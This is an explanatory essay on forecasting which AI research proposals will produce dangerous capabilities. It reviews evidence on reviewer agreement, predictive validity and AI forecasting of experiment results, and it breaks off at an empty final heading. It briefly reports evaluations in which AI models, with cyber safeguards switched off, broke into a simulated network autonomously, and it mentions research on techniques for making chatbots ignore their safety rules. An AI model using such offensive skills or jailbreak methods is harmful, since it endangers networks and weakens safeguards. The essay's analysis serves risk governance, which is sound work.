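# Predicting which AI research will lead to dangerous general capabilities

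## What a reviewer would have to foresee

Prospective review means judging the risk of a research project from its proposal or plan, before the work begins. Ethics boards have long reviewed medical experiments on people this way, and committees in several countries do the same for work with dangerous pathogens. Prospective review of AI research is still mostly an idea. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one of the most far-reaching versions, a treaty whose technical body would classify some lines of AI research as controlled and others as prohibited.

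Any such scheme requires the reviewer to forecast, from a description of work that has not yet been done, whether that work will help produce a dangerous general capability. Such a capability is an ability of an AI system that carries over to many tasks and could enable serious harm, through misuse by people or through the system's own actions.

A reviewer of proposed research has less evidence than someone testing a model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for safety standards, would have developers check their models for dangerous capabilities during training and immediately after it. At that stage, a tester can set the model a task, watch what happens, and repeat the run if the result looks odd. The reviewer has only a few pages of plans, written by researchers who don't yet know how their experiments will turn out.

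Predicting which research will be dangerous is harder than testing a finished model, but a test can come too late. Scher and colleagues argue that once somebody has trained a model that could do catastrophic harm, governments have to control its use as well as further training. They also worry about research that reduces the computation needed for training. They cite a trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, but some ideas cause a sudden drop. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced it by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. Regulators who watched only the largest training runs could miss an idea like that until somebody had used it.

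### Two capabilities that exist now

Skill at breaking into computer networks is the clearest current case. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public would not get the same help, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. Still, they worked without human guidance and found routes that nobody had planted, as AISI explained in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute's chief executive,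 Henry de Zoete, said AISI had expected the network to hold for much longer.

AISI believes that cyberattack ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming, without developers training for it, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A reviewer would therefore have to foresee that a proposal to make models better at long programming tasks could also make them better at hacking, even if the proposal doesn't mention it.

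Skill at AI research is another example, though its harm is less direct. A system that speeds up AI research makes other capabilities arrive sooner, so everybody has less time to prepare for them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the AI company Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmark analysis, and a tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of METR's findings.

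Both areas appear in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, next to biological and chemical capabilities. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) proposes, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it does not behave as its makers intended. Under that assumption, a reviewer does not have to guess who will use the system or why, but still has to predict its abilities.

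### The chain of judgments

Suppose a team proposes a new way for models to retain what they learned on earlier tasks. The project will produce a dangerous general capability only if four things happen. First, the method has to do in experiments what the proposal promises. Second, other developers have to adopt it, or it has to noticeably improve leading systems, and most working methods do neither. Third, its effects have to spread beyond the tasks the team tested. Fourth, the wider ability has to be one that could enable serious harm beyond what existing systems already allow.

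The probability of the whole sequence is a product:

P(danger) = P(works) × P(matters | works) × P(general | works and matters) × P(harmful | works, matters and general)

The vertical bar means "given that". Each factor after the first is a conditional probability, the chance of a step once the earlier steps have happened. To use invented numbers, there might be a 30% chance that the method works, 10% that it then matters, 10% that its effects then spread, and 20% that the result is then dangerous.

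0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0006

That is six in ten thousand, or about one project in 1,700.

Small errors compound along such a chain. A reviewer who doubled each of the invented figures would arrive at 0.0096, or nearly one in a hundred. One who halved each of them would arrive at 0.0000375, or about one in 27,000, which is 256 times lower.

Multiplying several fractions gives a small number almost regardless of what the fractions are, which should make a reader suspicious of the method. One mistake is to forget that each probability should assume the earlier steps have already happened. Perhaps only 2% of all machine-learning methods have effects that spread widely, but for a method that has already worked and caught on, the right figure might be 10% or 50%. Using 2% would then understate the risk at least fivefold. Another mistake is to leave out other routes to danger. A project can fail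 at its stated aim but produce a technique that matters, or do little until somebody combines it with another team's work. The product covers only one path, and the full probability is the sum over all of them.

### Whether a suspicion justifies acting

The reviewer, or whoever sets the reviewer's rules, must make a fifth judgment about whether the suspicion is strong enough to stop the project, delay it or attach conditions. In the simplest version, stopping is worthwhile when the probability of danger, multiplied by the harm that stopping would avert, exceeds the value lost by stopping. At the invented probability of 0.0006, a project should stop if the possible harm is 10,000 times its value, because the expected harm is then six times its value. If the possible harm is only 1,000 times its value, the expected harm is 0.6 times its value and the project should go ahead. Two reviewers who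 agree on every earlier judgment can therefore reach opposite verdicts if they estimate the harm differently.

Calling a capability "dangerous" is partly a value judgment, and more technical knowledge will not remove that part. OpenAI's framework describes a benefit as well as a harm for each capability it tracks. For example, the biological skill that could help someone make a weapon also helps others find cures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says that capabilities are easier to evaluate than risk, and treats a capability threshold (a level of ability that triggers extra safety measures) as a kind of risk acceptance criterion, so someone has to decide how much risk to accept. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10% chance of human extinction as intolerable. They would therefore restrict research, though they concede that doing so is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

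Specialists can disagree about a model's capabilities even when they are able to examine it. METR had extensive private data when it wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A panel with only a proposal to read will presumably disagree more.

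Stopping a project also averts harm only to the extent that nobody else produces the same result. In the earlier case, the expected harm was six times the project's value. If there is a 95% chance that another team would produce the same result anyway, and the delay has no value, stopping averts expected harm of only 0.3 times the project's value and is no longer justified.

It is hard to say how often this happens with individual research ideas, but leading AI systems certainly have close followers. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, an earlier and easier AISI network, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then reached a similar level. In AISI's internal evaluations, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the frontier in cyber ability by 6 to 10 months in 2025. AISI has since measured a narrower gap, but it cautioned that this does not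 predict whether open-weight models will replicate the more recent jumps. Scher and colleagues think that an American pause without China might gain about six months.

These lags are for whole models, and they mix independent discovery with imitation. A follower may have reached the result alone, read the leader's papers, or just learned from the leader's success that it was possible. Stopping the leader delays the result by at most the length of the lag if followers work independently, but could delay it much longer if they imitate. To tell which is happening, a reviewer would need to know what other groups are working on, including unpublished work, and the proposal contains none of that information.

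### Measures of a reviewer's skill

One measure used in studies of expert judgment is inter-rater agreement, the extent to which reviewers who independently judge the same project reach the same verdict. Raw percentages overstate it because some verdicts match by chance. Two reviewers who each flag a tenth of all projects at random will agree on 82% of them, mostly ones that neither flagged. Researchers therefore often report a corrected figure, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

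Predictive validity is how closely scores given in advance track what later happens. It is usually measured by the correlation between scores and outcomes, a number between −1 and 1. At 1, outcomes rise in a straight line with scores; at 0, there is no straight-line relation; below 0, higher scores go with worse outcomes. When a straight line predicts outcomes from a single score, the square of the correlation is R-squared, the share of the variation in outcomes that the scores account for. A correlation of 0.3 gives an R-squared of 0.09, which leaves 91% of the variation unexplained.

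Low agreement between reviewers limits how well their scores can predict outcomes. If two reviewers' scores correlate at only 0.25 and their errors are independent, one reviewer's scores can correlate with any outcome at no more than 0.5, the square root of 0.25. Averaging several reviewers' scores raises this limit. High agreement doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, since all the reviewers can make the same mistake.

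Range restriction, by contrast, makes reviewers look less accurate than they are. Funders usually learn the outcomes only of projects they funded, which scored well, and among those the scores hardly differ. If scores and outcomes are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5 across all proposals, a funder that follows up only the top-scoring fifth would measure a correlation of about 0.26.

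Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events occur. If a calibrated forecaster gives a hundred events a 10% chance each, about ten of them will happen. A reviewer who gives every project the average risk would be calibrated but of no use, because the forecasts wouldn't distinguish riskier projects from safer ones.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the measures come from a table of counts. The figures here are invented, and they make dangerous projects far more common than anyone expects them to be.

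| | Later proved dangerous | Proved harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 32 | 62 |
| Let through | 10 | 128 | 138 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The base rate is the share of all projects that are dangerous, here 40 of 200, or 20%. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous projects that the reviewers flag, 30 of 40, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless projects that they flag, 32 of 160, or 20%. Precision is the share of flagged projects that are dangerous, 30 of 62, or 48%. People easily confuse sensitivity with precision, and the gap between them widens as dangerous projects get rarer.

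### Why nobody has tested this directly

The ideal study would collect thousands of AI proposals, have reviewers flag those they expect to be dangerous, let every project go ahead, and fill in that table some years later. No such study appears to exist.

It would be hard to test how well reviewers predict which projects will prove dangerous. A working review scheme would stop some projects, and nobody would find out whether the reviewers were right about those. Dangerous projects may also be too rare to measure reviewers' accuracy. At a hypothetical rate of 0.0006, a sample of 5,000 proposals would contain about three. It is also unclear which projects to label dangerous. GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to break into networks draws on many pieces of research, and there is no agreed way to decide which of them "proved dangerous".

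Some recent work addresses a related question but does not cover danger. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) scores proposals by how well they match later publications. The researchers caution that such a match is not the same as novelty, correctness or benefit to society. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the evidence on risks from future AI capabilities consists of modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis.

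Scher and colleagues write that the field lacks reliable methods to predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities, and they take this as a reason to set conservative limits early. It is also a problem for their scheme, because the officials deciding which research to control and which to prohibit would be using the same unreliable methods. They could reply that banning broad categories takes less foresight than judging projects one at a time. That is true, but broad bans would also stop more harmless projects.

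Researchers have studied the links separately, mostly in other settings. Machine-learning specialists have tried to predict the results of experiments, grant panels have scored proposals whose influence others could later count, forecasters have predicted when technologies would arrive, and biologists have screened research for misuse. None of this work applies to AI review without qualification. Grant panels look for promise and pay no particular attention to harm, and range restriction makes their record hard to interpret. Biologists look for harm, but they can start from a list of pathogens known to kill people, and AI reviewers have no comparable list of methods.

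## Predicting whether an AI method will work

The first factor in the chain, P(works), is the easiest to study, because anyone can check a prediction by running the experiment. Several research groups have tested such predictions for machine-learning methods. Most wanted to save computing power by skipping ideas that would fail. None was screening for danger, but a reviewer of risky research would have to make the same kind of prediction.

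### Picking the better of two ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, could predict which of two methods had performed better on more benchmarks (standard tests with a numerical score). Each question came from a published paper that had compared the two methods, for example two techniques for making a chatbot ignore its safety rules. The researchers read a description of each method and a list of the benchmarks used, but did not see the results.

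The 45 pairs covered five topics, with five researchers assigned to each topic, and each judgment took about nine minutes. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9%, about what guessing would give. Wen and colleagues also identified the most accurate researcher in each topic, and those five were right on 27 pairs, or 60.0%. That score is inflated because they were selected by their scores on the same pairs. If five people guess at random on nine pairs, the average number per topic, the best of them will typically get about 69% right.

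The sample is too small to show that experts have no skill at all. For a forecaster who is right half the time, the standard error over 45 pairs is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 45) ≈ 0.075

and the 95% margin is about twice that, or 15 percentage points. The panel's true accuracy on pairs like these could plausibly lie anywhere from 35% to 63%. So the panel may have been guessing, or it may have had a modest skill that would be worth using. The result does count against the idea that a vote of specialists gets 70% or 80% of such questions right. Reliably telling a forecaster who is right 55% of the time from a coin would take nearly 800 pairs.

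The researchers didn't agree with each other much either. Their individual answers matched the majority 75.1% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if five people answered by tossing coins.

Wen and colleagues compared the experts with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model they had further trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and connected to a search tool for papers. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right, or 64.4%, with a 95% range of 50% to 77%. If the model and the panel were equally good and made their mistakes independently, a gap of at least seven pairs in either direction would still occur about 17% of the time, so the model's lead is only suggestive. Its result on the full test is much more certain, at 77% of 1,585 pairs with a margin of about two points. But that 77% isn't comparable with the experts' 48.9%, because the experts never attempted the full test and the 45 pairs were a harder subset.

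The scoring rules also differed. The model answered every pair twice, with the order of the ideas swapped, and an answer that changed with the order counted as wrong. Guessing at random each time would score 25% under that rule. The experts answered only once, so the comparison, if anything, slightly understates the model's performance relative to theirs.

Product testing offers a parallel, since companies often show two versions of a web page to different users and measure which does better. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 experienced practitioners tried to predict the outcomes of 50 such tests. They were right 48.5% of the time, and their most confident answers were hardly better, at 49.3%. Taking their majority vote didn't help either. It got 24 of the 50 right, apparently because the practitioners had made the same mistakes.

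Real proposals might be easier to judge than Wen and colleagues' pairs. Both methods in each pair were good enough for somebody to put in a paper (a form of range restriction), whereas a reviewer also sees hopeless ideas, and a specialist can presumably spot some of those. Wen and colleagues also tested their system on unpublished ideas, each paired with an existing method, and it was right on 63.6% of 33 pairs. The 95% range is 47% to 78%, so this result is weak evidence.

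### Scoring a proposal before anyone does the work

Reviewers usually score one proposal at a time, as grant panels do, rather than choose between two rival methods. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) took ideas that experts had already scored and paid 43 other researchers to carry them out. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas and a language model had written 24. All were for new ways of prompting language models and were small enough to finish within three months. Each researcher received an idea at random within their preferred topics, worked on it for 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing who or what had come up with each idea.

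The table gives average scores out of 10, together with the correlation between an idea's score before the work and its score afterwards.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Correlation | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | −0.08 | 5.8 | 4.7 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.21 | 5.7 | 3.9 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.02 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 0.17 |
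| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.16 | 5.4 | 3.4 | −0.09 |

The AI ideas at first scored higher than the human ideas on every measure, but they lost that lead once people had tried them. Their score for effectiveness, the measure closest to whether a method works, fell by 1.9 points, while the human ideas' score barely changed.

The correlations matter more for prospective review. For the human ideas, average effectiveness was almost the same before and after, but the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.02. Like the reviewer who gives every project the average risk, the first reviewers judged the group correctly but could not tell which ideas would do well.

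These correlations are rough because they are based on so few ideas. The true correlations for effectiveness could be anywhere from somewhat below zero to about 0.5. The second set of reviewers will also have made errors, which would weaken any correlation. Even so, the table gives little evidence that reviewers can predict whether an idea will work.

The reviewers' comments help explain it. Those who read only the proposal paid little attention to the design of the experiments. They often assumed that the method would succeed and asked how interesting a success would be. One wrote, "This is pretty hard to predict." Reviewers of the finished work noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and gains too small to matter. In six of the AI projects, the researchers had planned a study with human raters but ran a cheaper automatic one instead. Leaving out those six projects did not change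 the conclusions.

A risk panel could deliberately make the same assumption and set P(works) to 1. It would then rarely miss a danger by underrating a method. But if only three in ten methods work, as in the invented figures earlier, the panel would overstate the average risk more than threefold. It would also treat promising and hopeless methods alike.

Experts don't always prefer AI proposals. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), blinded reviewers compared AI proposals with papers that researchers published that year, and the proposals lagged least in presentation and most in expected success. Published papers are a tougher comparison than the ideas Si and colleagues collected. Still, a reviewer who has only the text may mistake a well-written proposal for one that is likely to work.

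### Predicting how large an effect will be

For safety purposes, a method that slightly improves a score is very different from one that greatly improves it. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked language models to predict the size of the change as well as its direction. They used eight tasks from past Kaggle competitions, public contests in which entrants write programs to make predictions from data. The tasks included estimating taxi fares and recognising dog breeds. For each task, they had three models propose changes to a middling solution, 288 changes in all. Half were meant to improve the score, and the other half were meant to lower it while still looking like changes a competent researcher might suggest.

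The same models then wrote the code and ran it. Bansal and colleagues dropped 19 ideas, mostly because of failed runs, which left 269 outcomes. Five models predicted the new score from the idea's description, the existing program and the exact code changes. To compare tasks, the researchers divided each change in score by the standard deviation of all the score changes on that task (σ).

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was the best forecaster, with an R-squared of 0.49, and it got the direction right 82% of the time. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, was the worst, at 0.13 and 69%. Results also varied widely by task. Opus 5.5 had an R-squared of 0.94 on spotting abusive comments but 0.39 on dog breeds. In one dog-breed experiment, it predicted that a tenfold stronger penalty on large weights in the starting classifier would lower the score by 1.29σ, but the score rose by 1σ.

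These forecasts are useful, and some of the unexplained half may be noise, since Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once. But all five models underestimated large changes. When a change improved the score by 2σ, the best model had predicted an improvement of about 1.2σ on average, and the worst about 0.5σ.

Part of this is unavoidable, because a forecaster with incomplete information should hedge towards the average, and should hedge more the less information it has. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, a line fitted to its predictions against the real changes has a slope equal to its R-squared. For Opus 5.5 that would be 0.49, but the measured slope was 0.61, so its predictions were slightly bolder than its information justified. When it predicted a change of 1σ, the real change averaged about 0.8σ (0.49 / 0.61). Scaling all its predictions up would therefore make them worse. It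 lacks information about which modest-looking ideas will turn out to be large.

That weakness does little harm to a researcher choosing experiments to run, who can try another idea if the first disappoints. Bansal and colleagues estimate, under a simple statistical model, that the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest achieves about 70% of the gain of the best idea available.

A reviewer who is looking for rare, large effects has a harder job. Suppose real changes and prediction errors follow normal distributions with the figures for Opus 5.5, and the reviewer flags any idea with a predicted gain of at least 2σ. The reviewer would flag an idea whose real gain is exactly 2σ only about one time in ten. Lowering the threshold to 1σ raises that to nearly two in three, but the reviewer would then flag about an eighth of all ideas, when only about 2% of all ideas have a real gain of 2σ or more. The direction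 score of 82% does not reflect this difficulty, because most of the ideas had modest effects and a forecaster can get their signs right without recognising any breakthroughs.

Another hint that large effects are not obvious in advance comes from *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), which sorted pairs of methods by how far apart their results were. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right on 62% of the pairs with the closest results and 56% of those with the widest gaps. There were only 91 pairs in the widest group, so the drop may be chance, but there is no sign that GPT-5 found wider gaps easier to predict. Models that the researchers had trained on past results did generally do better as the gap widened.

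### What past results add

Training on past results also raised accuracy overall. A small model that Mule and colleagues trained on earlier outcomes reached 77.1%, against 61.1% for the much larger GPT-5. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from about 52% to 77%. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, gave models an analysis of the data instead of past results. The models picked the better of two untried solutions 61.5% of the time across 18,438 pairs.

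The most thorough evidence on predicting from past records comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*. A "research world model" is a language model that predicts an experiment's result before anybody runs it. The researchers assembled 2,653 records of real experiments in nine settings, including training small language models from scratch, improving a model's mathematics and making a model run faster. The experiments had used about 172,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The team put the records into Claude Opus 5's prompt, without retraining it, and asked it to predict the results of experiments it had not seen.

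The measure of success was rank correlation, a correlation that compares only the order of the predictions with the order of the results. The model averaged 0.51 across five settings when it had no records, and reached 0.77 when it had records from the same setting. Records from other settings helped less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate test on five kinds of small language model.

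Giving the model records improved its predictions more than extra reasoning did. In one setting, increasing the reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort raised it to 0.89. The researchers repeated the test with 13 models, and the weakest model with records did better than the strongest without them.

A review panel with a large file of past experiments, including failures, might therefore judge new proposals much better than an equally clever panel without one. But AI companies own most such records, and failed experiments are rarely published. Wang and colleagues note that better prediction could speed up AI capabilities development, or concentrate advantages in organisations with large archives.

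Past results can also mislead. One proposed change involved Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training. Similar changes had mostly helped in other settings, so a simple statistical method that looks up the nearest past cases predicted a gain. But the system already used Muon, and the change made it worse. The language model had predicted the loss almost exactly without any records of past cases.

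The benefit shrinks as new work becomes less like the old. When Mule and colleagues tested their trained models on newer benchmarks outside language processing, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the best score was 49%, a steep drop from 77%. GPT-5 scored 46%. Both scores are still better than blind guessing because, as in Wen and colleagues' test, answers that changed with the order of the ideas counted as wrong. The drop is a problem for prospective review, since the proposals that most need careful review may be the ones least like past work.

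### Choosing experiments step by step

Each forecast so far was made once, by somebody who read a plan and committed to an answer. Working researchers instead try an idea on a small scale, look at the result and decide what to do next, which is easier.

In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 pairs of candidate solutions to machine-learning tasks and asked which in each pair would lead to the better result. From reading alone, three leading models were right 65% to 67% of the time, and a combination of all three reached 69%. When a model could first run small pilot experiments, accuracy rose to 79% with five minutes of testing, 83% with thirty minutes and 84% with four hours. Most of the improvement came from the first five minutes. A modest pilot result might be more useful to a review panel than another round of expert opinion, although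 getting one means the work has already begun.

Pilot experiments and the chance to try again help even a poor forecaster. If each experiment independently has a 30% chance of success, a team that runs ten has a 97% chance of at least one success. The team can be wrong most of the time and still make progress, while the reviewer has to judge the first plan.

The distinction matters because AI systems are improving much faster at the step-by-step task. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests "experimental research taste", meaning skill at designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. It has eight research problems, such as selecting the data on which to train a language model. A human or a model decides which experiments to run, and a separate AI system, which is the same for all participants, writes the code and reports the results. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours on a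 single H100 chip.

The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. They measured how much computing a model needed to reach the same score. A model that needs half as much gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost of the human attempts. The multiplier for the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

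The multiplier measures only how quickly a model reaches a given score. The quality of models' final results, relative to the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also designed the problems to give quick, clear feedback. When they hid the scoring method on four of them, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. The strongest human experts kept one advantage by measuring how much results varied between identical runs and ignoring any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, a leading model whose transcripts the researchers examined, rarely repeated an experiment to check.

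The same project also tested one-off prediction, where progress has been slower. Models read the plan for an experiment, along with earlier experiments from the same attempt and their scores, and predicted the next score. Over 1,173 experiments, the newest models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of that gap around October 2030. So a model can already be better than experts at steering a project but still mediocre at predicting the result of a single experiment.

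*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) found a similar split on a smaller scale. Six leading models proposed 415 small experiments based on recent papers, predicted whether each would pass a threshold, and ranked them. A separate system then attempted all of them. The models' predictions were more accurate than predicting the average success rate every time, but there was no good evidence that a model's top-ranked experiment was a better choice than the first one it proposed.

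Rapid progress at the step-by-step task both helps and hinders reviewers. AI systems could run pilots for a review panel, but they also make it easier for an approved project to move far from its original plan. The more often a team changes direction in response to results, the less reviewers can tell from the proposal where the work will end up.

### Scores on known benchmarks

In all of the AI studies that checked forecasts against experiments, the forecaster knew what counted as success, so none of the studies tested whether people can predict an ability that nobody had thought to measure. Wen and colleagues listed the benchmarks, and Bansal and colleagues named the competition and its scoring rule. In the language-model training experiments of Wang and colleagues, the outcome was how well a model predicts text. A lower error usually means a better model, but you can't tell from it whether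 the model has also become better at breaking into computer networks.

The forecasters in Bansal and colleagues' study also had more information than a reviewer would, because they saw the changes to the code. The three strongest models did worse when they had only the description of the idea. The experiments were also small. The language models that Wang's team trained from scratch had 100 million to 190 million parameters, far fewer than leading systems, and a method can behave differently at a larger scale.

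Perhaps most importantly, these tests contain few if any of the ideas that a safety reviewer would most want to catch. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions by originality. Most reused published techniques, alone or in combination, and some modified them. No submission from the AI systems or the human experts contained a structural component that was new to the literature. A forecaster could therefore do well on all of these problems without having to recognise something like the transformer from its description.

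## Predicting how much a research project will matter

The second factor in the chain, P(matters | works), is the chance that a working method catches on with other developers or noticeably improves leading systems. Nobody appears to have tracked a large set of AI proposals to see which ones mattered in this way. The closest evidence comes from grant panels, mostly in medicine, and from machine-learning conferences. Much of a grant reviewer's job is to judge whether a project will be important, though not whether it will be dangerous.

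### Agreement between reviewers

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. They had 43 reviewers score and critique a pool of 25 grant applications. The reviewers' scores and comments showed no agreement about quality. Reviewers also differed in how they converted strengths and weaknesses into scores, so two who found the same number of weaknesses could give different scores.

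All 25 applications had won funding, some only after a revision, so the reviewers were mostly comparing good proposals with each other. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) looked at the full range of applications instead, using a sample of 2,076 submitted to the NIH. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between applications. A single reviewer's reliability, which equals the expected correlation between two reviewers independently scoring the same applications, was 0.34. The average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.61. The figures were nearly the same for a set of 72 applications to another body.

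When Erosheva and colleagues kept only the better-scored applications, the estimate shrank, and it reached zero once they had dropped about the bottom third. Part of that fall comes from their method, because they selected applications using the same scores whose agreement they then measured. Selecting by other reviewers' scores should lower the estimate less. For example, if three other reviewers had chosen the top 18%, and everything followed a normal distribution, a single reviewer's reliability would fall from 0.34 to about 0.2. That is still above the 95% range for Pier and colleagues' result, which is 0 to 0.14. Range restriction therefore probably explains much of their estimate of zero, but perhaps not all of it.

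A larger experiment also found low agreement. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, analyzed the scores that 412 scientists gave to 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviewers per proposal. They estimated that the average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of only 0.2, and that it would take twelve reviewers to reach 0.5. For "significance", the criterion closest to whether a project will matter, it would take 17 to 21. Reviewers agreed most about the applicant, possibly because publications and past grants are easy to count. All of the proposals had eventually won funding, so these estimates probably understate reliability for a panel that sees every submission.

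The most recent evidence comes from Norway, where Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews from four funders for *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026). A single reviewer's reliability ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. They had expected outside specialists to agree with each other more than ordinary panel members did, but the specialists disagreed more, by about 15% of the average. Only 3% of the variation in disagreement came from stable habits of individual reviewers, so training or replacing a few erratic reviewers would not help much.

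Some funders report more agreement among reviewers. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which covers a large European research programme, found very high agreement, even between independent assessments. The researchers suggest that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason. If so, the result is less impressive, because reviewers who give almost every proposal a high mark will agree closely without distinguishing between the proposals.

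Machine learning has its own evidence, because the NeurIPS conference, one of the field's largest, has twice sent a sample of submissions to two independent committees. The committees judged finished papers, which should be easier than judging plans. In 2014 the organisers chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions, according to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), and the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) describes the 2021 repeat, in which the committees disagreed on 23.0% of papers. If each committee had accepted 22.7% of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35.1%:

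2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 0.351

Corrected for chance, the committees' agreement was about 0.34. They disagreed on only 23% of papers because most papers were easy rejections. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half. Of the 558 papers that one committee rejected, the other accepted 96, including 13 as "spotlights", an honour reserved for stronger work. Some of the disagreements were close calls, and the rate falls to 16.0% if a narrow acceptance and a narrow rejection count as agreement.

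Grant reviewers also agree more about weak work. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81% to 82% of the poorer applications, but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Chance agreement explains some of that gap, because reviewers reject most applications. A panel judging which projects are dangerous would similarly agree about the many projects that nobody suspects and disagree mostly about the few that somebody does.

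### What a bigger panel can fix

The usual remedy for unreliable reviewers is to average more of them. Suppose each score is the sum of a part that all reviewers share and an independent error, and that scores have a variance of 1. If one reviewer's reliability is r₁, the shared part has variance r₁ and the error has variance 1 − r₁. Averaging n reviewers leaves the shared part alone and divides the variance of the error by n. The reliability of the average is therefore r₁ / (r₁ + (1 − r₁)/n), which simplifies to the Spearman–Brown formula:

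rₙ = n × r₁ / (1 + (n − 1) × r₁)

With five reviewers and a single-reviewer reliability of 0.2, this gives

r₅ = (5 × 0.2) / (1 + 4 × 0.2) = 1 / 1.8 ≈ 0.56

The correlation between the panel's average score and any later outcome can be at most the square root of that figure, about 0.75. The table gives this maximum for other panels. The top row is roughly what Forscher and colleagues' results imply for one reviewer, and the bottom row uses the figure from Erosheva and colleagues' full range of applications.

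| Reliability of one reviewer | Ceiling with 1 reviewer | With 3 | With 5 | With 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

A ceiling of 0.75 still allows many mistakes about individual projects. If scores are normally distributed and the panel of five flags the tenth of projects it scores highest, it will catch only about half of the projects that an enormous panel would have put in the top tenth. The enormous panel could also be wrong about which projects matter.

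The formula also requires reviewers to make their errors independently, but panels usually talk before they settle on a score. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, compared mock NIH panels that had scored the same applications. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers, corrected for chance, was only 0.08. Discussion raised agreement within each panel to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05 because the panels had reached different conclusions. A unanimous verdict from a risk panel would be much better evidence if the members had written down their scores before they met.

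### Scores and later citations

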